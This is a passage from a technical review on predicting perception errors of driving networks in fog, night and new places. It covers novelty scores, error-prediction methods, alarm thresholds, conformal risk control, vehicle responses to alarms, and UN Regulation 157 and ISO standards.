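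The method collects the outputs for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels of each class and computes their average and covariance. For a new pixel that the network labels as car, the score is the distance between its outputs and the car average, taking the covariance into account. If the network often splits its outputs between car and truck on correct car pixels, a similar split on a new pixel adds little to the distance, while an unusual split, such as between car and sky, adds more. The system rejects pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold.

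Henriksson and colleagues tested three Cityscapes-trained networks on images from four datasets. They measured coverage in pixels and defined risk as one minus IoU on the accepted pixels. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table shows results for two of the networks. AUROC here measures how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones.

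| Test set | PSPNet: mIoU / AUROC / coverage at 15% risk | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101): mIoU / AUROC / coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5 / 0.89 / 99.2% | 81.0 / 0.88 / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8 / 0.76 / 86.2% | 74.7 / 0.79 / 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 59.4 / 0.64 / 0.3% | 68.8 / 0.69 / 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9 / 0.63 / 0.1% | 57.5 / 0.73 / 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 / 0.61 / 0.2% | 57.3 / 0.69 / 0.1% |

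On KITTI-360, recorded in and around Karlsruhe, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels cut the DeepLabv3+ network's risk from about 25% to 15%. On BDD100K, reaching 15% would have required rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. Rejecting half of the pixels lowered that network's risk from about 43% to 28.6% on BDD100K and from 31% to 15.2% on A2D2. The distance was therefore still informative for the best network, but not enough to meet the requirement.

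The ranking was worst where the networks made the most mistakes. Across the three networks, AUROC fell from almost 0.9 on Cityscapes to between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. For PSPNet, risk on several test sets rose as the threshold became stricter, because the system rejected correct pixels and kept wrong ones. Henriksson and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

Two features of the test make the results look better than a vehicle could achieve. The thresholds ran in 60 steps from the smallest to the largest distance in each image, and Henriksson and colleagues describe this per-image scaling as infeasible during driving. Coverage also gives every pixel the same weight. Pedestrians often cover less than 1% of an image, so a system could reject every pedestrian pixel and still report 99% coverage. Risk counts only accepted pixels, so the rejected pedestrians would not raise it.

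Some of the measured errors on the other datasets also come from different labelling rules rather than real mistakes, so no novelty score can predict them. A2D2 splits some Cityscapes classes more finely, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from normal street, and Henriksson and colleagues did not merge these finer classes. KITTI-360's labels follow the Cityscapes style, which may be one reason for the better results on that dataset.

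### Tests within a single dataset

Comparing images from one source avoids many of these problems. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) show how much the result can change. They wanted to find, without labels, the few clips in a fleet's recordings that people should review, such as clips of reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres.

Their score works as follows:

1. A fixed video network, V-JEPA 2, turns each pair of frames into a list of 1,024 numbers.
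2. A small added network sees the numbers for the same pair of frames with half of the picture blanked out, and learns to predict the numbers for the complete pair. It trains only on nuScenes clips.
3. For a new clip, the score is the average cosine distance between the prediction and the true numbers. A clip that is hard to predict counts as novel.

Average precision measured how well the score ranked review-worthy clips above ordinary ones. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the share of review-worthy clips.

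| Test | Average precision | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Review-worthy clips mostly from Waymo and BDD100K, ordinary clips from nuScenes | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| All clips from nuScenes | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The same trained network produced both results. In the first test, the score mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from, since it separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965. Within nuScenes, a nearest-neighbour novelty score was also not meaningfully better than chance. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same video features reached 0.50, so the features contained information about which clips mattered that the novelty score did not capture.

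A clip can deserve review without containing a perception error, as when a car runs a red light and the network labels every pixel correctly. The study is therefore indirect evidence about error, and it covers one encoder and one way of blanking out the picture. It is still a good reason to distrust a link between novelty and error that has been tested only across datasets, because that link could disappear in the same way.

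No published study appears to have run the equivalent test for perception error, which would correlate a novelty score with error, image by image, within a single weather or light condition of ACDC or BDD100K. The nearest ones differ in the score or in how they group the images:

- **ACDC.** *Semantic Prism* (2026) applied a network trained on Cityscapes to all 406 validation images and measured how well its uncertainty picked out wrongly labelled pixels. AUROC was 0.890 for maximum softmax probability and 0.908 for the paper's own score. Neither is a novelty score, and the figures pool fog, night, rain and snow.
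- **BDD100K.** *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) predicts whether the detector YOLOv5 will fail on an image, using 6,127 images for training and 2,626 for validation. Its inputs are the weather, type of road and time of day, along with measures of brightness, contrast and blur. It does not measure distance from the detector's training images.

The test of the runway monitor described earlier comes closest to the missing test. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected images the perception model got right and images it got wrong almost equally often. But the test used runway images with artificial fog, and the monitor compared simple image properties instead of learned features. If feature-based novelty scores behave the same way on streets, they would be almost useless for choosing between frames in fog.

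ACDC has enough labelled images to test directly whether novelty scores rise with perception error. Its training and validation images can both be used to test a network trained only on Cityscapes, which gives 506 images at night and 500 in each other condition. If novelty and error were unrelated, and the images were independent, their rank correlation over 506 images would fall between about −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases. With the 106 night images of the validation set alone, the range would be about −0.19 to 0.19. Many frames come from the same drives, so the true ranges are somewhat wider.

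ACDC now also has labels for 1,503 of its normal-condition photographs, which did not exist when Sakaridis and colleagues ran their 2021 tests. No published comparison of novelty and error appears to use these labels. They would allow a test that removes most of the effect of place. For each pair of photographs of the same scene, an engineer could subtract the clear photograph's novelty score from the night photograph's, then do the same with the errors. A narrow, cluttered street that is always unfamiliar and difficult would raise the ordinary correlation between novelty and error, but it would add little to these differences. If error rose most in the scenes where novelty rose most, the score would be responding to the effects of darkness that harm perception.

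## Predicting perception error without labels

A network's average confidence on a frame can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Think before You Leap* (2024), which describes a video segmentation system that does its heavy computing on a nearby server, gives an example of two frames with similar pixel confidences where the segmentation network reached an mIoU of 0.63 on one and 0.80 on the other. The system therefore uses a separate small network, trained to assess performance from the segmentation network's outputs.

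Other researchers also predict error directly. Instead of labels, they use sources such as a record of past mistakes, a second sensor, or the agreement between several predictions.

### Learning from recorded mistakes

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained an alarm on a detector's own mistakes. They used 60% of a labelled dataset to train a Faster R-CNN to find cars and people, 20% to train the alarm and 20% to test it. The alarm needs images that the detector has not trained on, because a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. It works as follows:

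1. Run the detector on the images set aside for the alarm and compute the mAP of each frame.
2. Mark the worst k% of frames as failures. The engineer chooses k to suit the application.
3. Take the last feature map of the detector's backbone, the part that computes features, and record the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel.
4. Train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the frame is a failure.

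During driving, the alarm needs only the numbers from step 3. It outputs the probability that the frame's mAP is below the threshold, so it accounts for missed objects and badly placed boxes as well as false detections.

A novelty score can start from almost the same numbers, but this alarm also learns which frames went badly.

The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failures from other frames when the detector and the alarm were trained and tested on the same dataset.

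| Warning signal | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD100K, ResNet-18 | BDD100K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of confident boxes | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Average confidence of those boxes | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Classifier on features from an ImageNet network | 0.851 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.734 |
| Classifier on the detector's own features | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

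The detector's own features gave the best alarm in every column, but the first row suggests a simpler explanation for part of the KITTI result. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to be harder, so they treated a high number of boxes as a warning. An AUROC of 0.110 means that bad frames usually had fewer boxes than good ones. Treating a low number of boxes as the warning instead would give 0.890 with ResNet-50, better than the trained alarm.

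One possible reason is that a missed object lowers a frame's mAP more when the frame contains few objects. If the detector misses the only car in view, its average precision for cars is 0, while missing one car out of ten leaves it at about 0.9. The alarm may have learned partly to recognise nearly empty streets. On BDD100K, the reversed count would reach only about 0.64, so the trained alarm has a clearer advantage there.

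BDD100K contains real rain, snow and darkness, but these figures pool all of its frames, so part of the 0.795 to 0.820 could come from telling night from day, as in the earlier pooled examples.

*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) predicts the mAP of a sliding window of frames, because judging every frame separately can raise false alarms. It divides the range of mAP into equal bands, and a second network uses the detector's features to predict which band the window falls in. The true mAP changes little from one window to the next, so the prediction should be steadier. However, one very bad frame among many good ones has little effect on the prediction.

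### Re-creating the image

An early method, from *This is not what I imagined* (Haldimann, Blum and colleagues, 2019), uses a generative network trained on Cityscapes to redraw the street scene from the predicted labels. If the segmentation network labels a parked car as road, the drawing shows bare road there and does not match the camera image.

Haldimann and colleagues trained another network to judge whether a real patch and a generated patch show the same kind of thing. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because a red car may be blue in the generated image. The matching training pairs combined a real patch with its generated version, and the mismatched pairs combined a real patch with a generated patch from elsewhere that had different classes.

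The method was tested on 100 street images containing boats or snow, where the task was to find both objects of unknown classes and ordinary labelling mistakes. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.547, compared with 0.726 for the entropy of the softmax output. The generative network never trained stably, and even slight differences in brightness triggered detections where the labels were right.

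This sensitivity is a serious problem in bad weather and darkness. The generator was trained only on images of clear daytime streets, so it would probably produce a bright street from the labels of a night image, and the comparison would flag correct labels too. Haldimann and colleagues also tested the method on WildDash, a set of road images from around the world that includes real fog, rain and snow. They judged those results mainly from examples, and their only plot of scores combines all conditions.

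### Checking depth with a second sensor

*Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method by Löhdefink and colleagues, which predicts segmentation performance from the error in an image restored by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. Klingner and colleagues replaced image reconstruction with depth estimation, which a vehicle can check against distances that a LiDAR sensor measures with laser pulses.

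Their network has two outputs, a class and a distance for every pixel. The distance d counts as correct if it is close enough to the LiDAR reading d̄:

max(d / d̄, d̄ / d) < 1.25.

For a car that the LiDAR places at 20 metres, any estimate between 16 and 25 metres is correct. The depth accuracy A is the share of correct pixels among those with a LiDAR reading. A quadratic curve then converts it into a predicted mIoU:

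predicted mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁ · A + θ₂ · A².

Klingner and colleagues fitted the three constants on labelled validation images with added noise and adversarial attacks of various strengths, which showed how far each image's mIoU fell as its depth accuracy fell. The method depends on the segmentation and depth outputs failing together, which is more likely if they share layers. Sharing more layers improved the prediction.

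On KITTI, training the two outputs one after the other before training them together also reduced the error of the predicted mIoU. Combining the statistics of several frames reduced this error significantly but added a small delay.

The test had no fog, rain, snow or darkness. Noise and attacks may damage the two outputs differently than weather does. Fog also scatters the LiDAR's light, so the reference would get worse along with the camera. Depth accuracy could also stay high when a label is wrong, because a wet sidewalk mislabelled as road is still at the same distance.

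### Agreement between repeated runs

The method that Vogt and colleagues tested on rotated digits needs no record of mistakes and no second sensor. They also applied it to real driving images from BDD100K's segmentation subset. They inserted dropout layers into a DeepLabv3+ that had already finished training, ran it five times on each image, and counted how many runs chose each class for a pixel. If class c gets v_c of the n votes, the pixel's uncertainty is

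u = 1 − e^(v_max / n) / Σ_c e^(v_c / n),

where v_max is the count for the winning class and the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. If all five runs agree, u is 0. It is 0.35 for a vote of four to one and 0.45 for three to two. The formula ignores how confident each run was. The average of u over all pixels is the estimate for the frame.

Vogt and colleagues trained one network on day images and another on clear-weather images, then compared the estimate with the true error.

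| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.68 |
| Day | Dawn | 0.68 |
| Day | Night | 0.77 |
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 0.74 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.71 |
| Clear weather | Snow | 0.66 |

The correlation was about as strong in the unfamiliar conditions as in the familiar ones, and the weather was real. If each coefficient covers a single condition, this is good evidence that repeated runs can identify the worse frames within one night or one snowfall. It is unclear whether each one does, because Vogt and colleagues also write that they calculated the coefficients over all familiar and unfamiliar samples. A pooled coefficient for night would partly reflect the difference between night and day.

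A rank correlation also doesn't measure how close the estimate comes to the true error. For their plots, Vogt and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by a constant that matches it to the average error in the familiar condition. For example, if the average uncertainty by day is 0.02 and the average error is 20%, the constant is 10. An uncertainty of 0.03 at night then gives an estimate of 30%, but the true error could be 50% even if the uncertainty ranks the night frames well. Vogt and colleagues don't report the gap between estimated and true error for any condition.

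They are wrong to infer from correlations below 1 that the method tends to underestimate the error. An estimate of exactly half the true error is always too low but has a correlation of 1, and an estimate that is too high as often as too low can have a correlation below 1.

Five runs per frame take a lot of compute, so Vogt and colleagues also tried a single run on each of several consecutive frames. The estimate then depends on motion. With a window of nine frames, the average uncertainty rose from 0.065 at 30 frames per second to 0.118 at the lowest frame rate, because consecutive frames differed more. A fast drive could therefore produce a higher estimate than a slow one, even if the network labelled both equally well.

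### Agreement between altered images

Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, alter the image and keep the network fixed. If a network gives a pixel the same class in two altered versions of a photograph, they take the label as probably right. They use this agreement during training, so that a single run is enough while driving. Their method, γ-SSL, trains on labelled Cityscapes images and on unlabelled images from the place where the vehicle will drive:

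1. For each class, average the features of its labelled pixels into a prototype. The certainty of a new pixel is its cosine similarity to the nearest prototype.
2. Make two versions of an unlabelled image by cropping, resizing and changing colours, and check which pixels get the same class in both.
3. Set a threshold γ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. If 70% of the pixels are consistent, the 30% with the lowest similarity count as uncertain.
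4. Train the network to make the certain pixels more consistent, which pulls their features toward the prototypes and away from those of the uncertain pixels.

Step 3 matches only the number of pixels, so some uncertain pixels may be consistent at first. Repeating the steps should make the uncertain and inconsistent pixels overlap more. The method also has to spread the features out, because the network can otherwise reach near-perfect consistency by moving all the features onto a few prototypes, which would be the wrong ones for most features.

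The unlabelled images came from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands. Williams and colleagues labelled about 700 other images for testing. A network trained only on Cityscapes classified 57.1% of the pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in Scotland. The images therefore differ from Cityscapes mainly in location, and some errors come from semantic shift, since Cityscapes has no class for horses or lochs.

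The table gives the AUROC for telling wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones. For BDD100K, the unlabelled training images came from that dataset.

| Method | London | New Forest | Scotland | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| Mahalanobis distance of features | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.641 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.758 |
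| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| γ-SSL, trained first on London images | n/a | 0.880 | 0.859 | n/a |

The Mahalanobis row directly tests how well a novelty score predicts error at each pixel. A wrong pixel lay farther from the training features than a correct one in only about 60% of pairs (an AUROC of about 0.60), not far above chance. The method's own cosine similarity, applied to features from the same layer without using unlabelled images, raised the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.80. The rest of the gain came from training on the unlabelled images.

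Williams and colleagues report relative gains over the next best model of up to 10.7% in AUROC and 19.2% in the area under the precision-recall curve, both in Scotland. For AUROC, the next best model is their own simpler γ-SSL, at 0.776. The gain is 16.9% over the best method from other researchers, Monte Carlo dropout, at 0.735. The precision-recall area rises from 0.744 for the next best model, a version of dropout, to 0.887.

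The precision-recall figure needs more caution because it counts correct pixels as positives, so a random score gets an area equal to the share of correct pixels. The model trained first on London images also segmented the Scotland images better, which raises its area even if its uncertainty ranks pixels no better. AUROC does not depend on the share of correct pixels.

A single measure of error prediction can be misleading. Williams and colleagues also measured the share of pixels that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Their full method reached at most 0.781 in Scotland. In a control experiment, a version whose features had collapsed onto the road prototype reached 0.902, because nearly all its labels were wrong and it marked them all as uncertain. They discounted the result, since no pixel was both correct and certain.

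### Training against misleading images

A model's uncertainty estimates can track its errors on training images but fail to do so on new ones. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training on images altered to cause mistakes. They start from SAM2, a large network that outlines whatever object a user points to, and add a part that estimates the uncertainty at each pixel.

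During training, one extra network changes the colours of individual objects and another slightly warps their shapes. Both look for changes that make segmentation worse and that separate uncertainty from error. Apart from a constant factor, the mismatch for a pixel with error e and uncertainty u, both between 0 and 1, is

e · e^(−u) + (1 − e) · e^u,

where the e in the powers is the constant 2.718. A confident mistake gets 1 and an uncertain mistake 0.37. A confident correct answer gets 1 and an uncertain correct answer 2.72. The formula therefore penalises needless doubt more than a confident mistake, and a driving system would probably need the opposite weighting. The segmentation network does not train directly on this term. It only learns to segment the altered images.

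Zhou and colleagues trained on one set of video frames, MOSE, and tested on 23 other sets without further training. Their main measure is the share of image patches that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, and they put chance at about 50%. The new training raised the average from 55.4% to 63.7%. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels was 0.81, and the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was 0.59. On some sets the network was uncertain even where it was right. Zhou and colleagues call this desirable caution, but a score that responds more to unfamiliarity than to error would also behave this way.

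The test sets include driving scenes from Cityscapes and WoodScape. Cityscapes shows clear daytime streets, and Zhou and colleagues group their test sets into objects, scenes, scientific images and first-person views, which does not separate them by weather or darkness. Each test object also came with three clicks placed using its true outline, which a vehicle would not have. The results are therefore evidence that this kind of training can help under covariate shift in general, but only weak evidence about fog or night.

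### When the error predictor meets new conditions

An error predictor learns which features accompany mistakes in its training conditions, but the perception network can make different mistakes in other conditions. For example, a predictor trained on daytime mistakes may learn that large smooth areas are usually labeled correctly, and would then miss the error when the network labels a black night sky as building.

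Rahman and colleagues tested for this by moving both the detector and the alarm to another dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |

The alarm trained on BDD100K was much less useful on KITTI, although BDD100K is the more varied dataset. The alarm trained on KITTI did slightly better on BDD100K than one trained on BDD100K itself. This may be because the detector trained on KITTI's daytime images failed on BDD100K's night images, which are easy to tell apart from day images.

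Other measures hid the weakness. The alarm with a ResNet-50 trained on BDD100K caught 81.4% of the bad frames on KITTI, compared with 52.4% on BDD100K. But an alarm can catch more bad frames by flagging more frames of every kind. For a curve of catch rate against false alarm rate with the usual outward bend, a catch rate t and a false alarm rate f satisfy

AUROC ≥ (1 + t − f) / 2.

With an AUROC of 0.587 and t = 0.814, f must be at least 0.64, so the alarm would also have flagged about two thirds of the good frames.

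Williams and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing the unlabelled images from each test area with Cityscapes images. The AUROC fell to 0.793 in London, 0.771 in the New Forest and 0.669 in Scotland. In Scotland, the hardest of the three, it was lower than that of Monte Carlo dropout. Their method therefore depends on unlabelled images from the new conditions.

Error prediction can still work in conditions absent from both sets of training images. On WildDash, which mixes places, weather and times of day from around the world, the model trained on unlabelled Scottish images reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the best competing method, an ensemble. This is the most encouraging result so far, but it pools all the conditions, so the model's performance in fog or at night alone could be much better or worse.

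The method by Klingner and colleagues has the same weakness in a simpler form, because its curve comes from noisy images. Suppose that under noise, a depth accuracy of 0.7 corresponds to an mIoU of 40%. If fog blurs distant depths but leaves most predicted labels correct, the same depth accuracy might correspond to 55%, but the curve would still give 40%.

Simulating the expected conditions does not reliably solve this. Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to imitate the test domains on which their baseline did worst, and added the generated images to the training set. The share of patches with matching accuracy and uncertainty fell from 55.4% to 48.9%, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.123 to 0.172. Checking whether a predictor still works in a new condition requires some labelled images from that condition, even if training it does not.

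## From a score to an alarm in a moving vehicle

A novelty or uncertainty score becomes an alarm once an engineer chooses a threshold and decides what the vehicle does when the score exceeds it. A camera records around 30 frames a second, and the weather almost always stays the same from one frame to the next. Both facts affect the engineer's choices, but tests on separate photographs leave them out.

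### Setting the threshold

The usual way to set the alarm threshold needs only normal images, such as clear daytime photographs that the perception network did not train on. The engineer scores each image and sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie above it. With 500 images, that is just below the 25th-highest score. This fixes how often the alarm fires in normal driving, but not how much fog it detects or how many perception errors it catches.

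Even the 5% is only an estimate. With 500 independent images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

At 30 frames a second, an hour of normal driving contains 108,000 frames, so a 5% false-positive rate flags 5,400 of them. Neighbouring frames are alike and tend to cross the threshold together, so many of these would merge into single alarms. If they came in runs of 200, the driver would get 27 false alarms an hour, each lasting about seven seconds. That is still far too many for a system that brakes or asks for help each time.

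At 30 frames per second, limiting false alarms to one frame an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 108,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an engineer would need about 324,000 independent normal frames without a false alarm. Three hours of video contain that many frames, but they are not independent because they show only a few streets in similar light.

When a condition is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged time. Suppose a vehicle drives for 100 hours, two of them in dense fog, and the alarm flags 95% of foggy frames and 5% of the others. It then flags 1.9 hours of fog and 4.9 hours of normal driving, so only 28% of the flagged time is foggy.

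### Averaging over time

Averaging the score over several frames reduces random variation. Averaging over n independent frames would divide the standard deviation by √n, but consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the gain is much smaller.

Suppose a score is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in clear weather and 2 in fog, a standard deviation of 1 in both, and an alarm threshold of 1. Scores from consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.99, so scores one second apart have a correlation of 0.74. The next table gives the results.

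| Averaging window | Share of clear driving flagged | Typical delay on entering fog | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 15.9% | None | 0 m |
| 1 second | 14.7% | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| 10 seconds | 6.9% | 5 s | 69 m |
| 60 seconds | 0.1% | 30 s | 417 m |

Averaging over one second barely helps, although it uses 30 frames. If those frames were independent, averaging would cut the false alarm rate to about 2 in 100 million. Averaging over a minute works well, but the vehicle drives about 400 metres into the fog before the average crosses the threshold.

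That delay may be acceptable for a 20-minute shower, but not for a 200-metre fog bank, which the vehicle crosses in 14 seconds. The minute-long average would reach only about 0.5 before the fog ended, so the alarm would usually not sound. An engineer could run two alarms together, one with a short window and a high threshold for sudden changes, the other with a long window and a lower threshold for mild ones.

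Averaging also can't remove a false alarm that has a lasting cause. If a road under dense trees raises the score for ten minutes, the average over any one of those minutes will be high too.

### Thresholds in weather that lasts

A threshold that works on average across mixed weather can fail in bad weather. Suppose an engineer wants a detector to miss at most 20% of objects and chooses its confidence threshold on 900 clear images and 100 foggy ones. At that threshold, the detector misses 15% of objects in the clear images and 45% in the foggy ones. The average across all 1,000 images is 18%, which meets the target. But in fog, a vehicle's camera records only foggy frames, so the detector misses 45% of objects for as long as the fog lasts.

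Conformal risk control is a statistical method that turns such a target into a guarantee. It picks the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfies

(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the target. The added 1 stands for a new image in which the detector misses everything. With α = 0.2 and 128 images, the observed miss rate can be at most 19.4%. With 20 images, it can be at most 16%.

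The guarantee holds on average for a new image that is exchangeable with the labelled ones, roughly a random draw from the same collection. A frame from a foggy drive is not a random draw from a mostly clear collection. The bound can cover this mismatch with an added term that grows with the total variation distance between the two sets. In the example above, if foggy and clear images never look alike, that distance is 0.9. Adding it to a target of 0.2 gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

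Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, compared a single threshold with a separate one for each condition. They tested YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs and left unchanged, on BDD100K and DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. The target was to miss at most 20% of objects.

| Test images | How they chose the threshold | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
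|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, all four conditions | Separately for each | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | One for all conditions | 25.1% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | On clear days | 28% to 36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separately for each | Within the 20% target | 43 to 117 |

The single threshold missed the target for fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the images. Separate thresholds met the target in every condition, but at night they did so by accepting so many low-confidence boxes that a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce up to about 3,500 false boxes every second. No threshold could have found many more objects, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of them even at the lowest confidence.

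There are two ways to repair the guarantee: give more weight to labelled images that resemble the current conditions, or calibrate separately within each weather group. Taylor and colleagues prefer calibrating by group, but they argue from earlier papers and did not test the two methods against each other. In one of those papers, weighting lowered the miss rate on artificial data with sudden changes from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. However, the bound for weighting still contains a distance that nobody can measure during driving. Calibrating by group avoids that term and needs only a weather label for each image.

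The weather label is a demanding requirement in a vehicle. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed on DAWN. The guarantee also covers only frames exchangeable with the rest of their group, and frames from a downpour are not exchangeable with a group of mostly drizzle frames.

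They therefore propose a different rule. A user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability p costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ · p, so the cheaper choice is to keep the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 10, the detector keeps every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. A separate model, trained on 21,831 BDD100K images, estimates this chance, p, from the detector's outputs. Adding up 1 − p over the kept boxes also gives the expected number of false alarms without labels. No similar sum gives the number of misses.

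Separate thresholds for each weather condition brought no gain by this measure, with a total cost 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This is compatible with the failure in fog, because the lowest total cost can include more misses in hard conditions. The probabilities were also inaccurate in unfamiliar weather. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cutoff were real, so the rule would have dropped some boxes it should have kept.

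A negative result from Taylor and colleagues bears directly on warning scores. They tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, its confidence values or the detector's features, and all three attempts failed tests whose criteria they had set in advance. They estimate that 87% to 91% of the gain from choosing each BDD100K image's threshold in hindsight is due to chance. The work is unfinished, and they still only plan to add a guarantee about misses to the new rule.

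### Weather classifiers, sensors and forecasts

An engineer can detect specific conditions, such as rain, using signals simpler than a novelty score. Most of these signals require few resources.

| Signal | What it responds to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and time-of-day classifier | Conditions that people labelled in its training images | Conditions without a label, such as smoke, and differences in severity within a label |
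| Rain sensor | Water on a patch of the windshield | Fog, a wet road after the rain has stopped |
| Light sensor or clock | Darkness | Whether street lamps light the scene well enough |
| Forecast | Weather over a wide area, hours ahead | The street in front of the vehicle |
| Map and satellite position | A new city or country | What looks different there |

An engineer can use labelled tests to relate these signals to perception error, which none of them measures. The DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes scored 50.0% mIoU on ACDC's rain images and 42.0% on its snow images. If a classifier gives a frame a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of snow, the expected mIoU is 0.7 × 50.0 + 0.3 × 42.0, or 47.6%.

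This estimate changes with error across conditions but is the same for every frame with the same weather probabilities. It is a useful baseline for novelty scores, which are worth using only if they identify the frames with higher error within a night or respond to conditions that nobody has tested.

A classifier whose only classes are clear, rain, snow and fog has to assign a dust storm to one of them. A novelty score could flag the storm even without a class for it, which is the best reason to use both.

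### Responses to an alarm

Hodge and colleagues note that developers need a plan for each alert, covering the immediate action, an assessment of its impact and the steps to fix the cause. In a moving vehicle there are four main immediate actions.

Slowing down helps if the perception network still detects objects, but later than usual. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 100 metres from about 95 km/h, within 40 metres from 58 km/h and within 20 metres from 39 km/h. The safe speed therefore depends on the distance at which the network now detects a pedestrian, which a novelty score does not give. Slowing down does not help much if the network mistakes the pedestrian for part of a wall at every distance.

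**Using other sensors**, on vehicles that have them, helps if those sensors fail in different conditions from the cameras. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness does not impair it the way it impairs a camera. A 2026 article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala describes footage, released that August by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which LiDAR clearly tracked children and dogs running on a dark road where the cameras struggled. Fog scatters LiDAR's light as well. Radar passes through fog better but produces a coarser picture.

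Handing over to a person takes time. UN Regulation 157, described below, gives the driver at least ten seconds before the vehicle begins an emergency stop. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 167 metres in that time, which is more than the visibility in the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes. The system must therefore keep driving safely for ten seconds in the conditions that triggered the alarm, which is a reason to warn early even if that causes more false alarms.

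A stopped car no longer needs to perceive the road ahead, but it is an obstacle to other traffic. False automatic braking illustrates this risk, although it comes from collision warnings rather than visibility alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks braking for obstacles that were not there, sometimes to a complete stop in the travel lane. However, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

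Each response should have its own threshold, because a needless stop does more harm than needless slowing. By the same reasoning as the rule for boxes, the vehicle should respond when the probability of danger exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a needless response and M is the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger has a harm of 20, needless slowing 1 and a needless stop in the lane 10, the vehicle should slow down at a probability of about 5% and stop at 33%. The calculation needs a probability of danger, so an engineer would first have to calibrate the novelty score against measured errors.

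### Operating limits in rules and standards

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the vehicle steers and controls its speed on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the system may operate, and the system has to detect when it is about to leave them and prompt the driver to take over. The regulation also requires a strategy for weather that shortens the sensors' detection range, such as not switching on, handing back control or reducing speed. The UN forum responsible for it has since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving, which relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case.

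ISO 34503 is a standard for describing an operational design domain. It sorts the conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, fog and light; and the traffic around the vehicle. A developer who follows it can write "rainfall up to a stated rate" instead of "light rain". ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the risks of AI in road vehicles. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), these include performance loss in situations missing from the training data.

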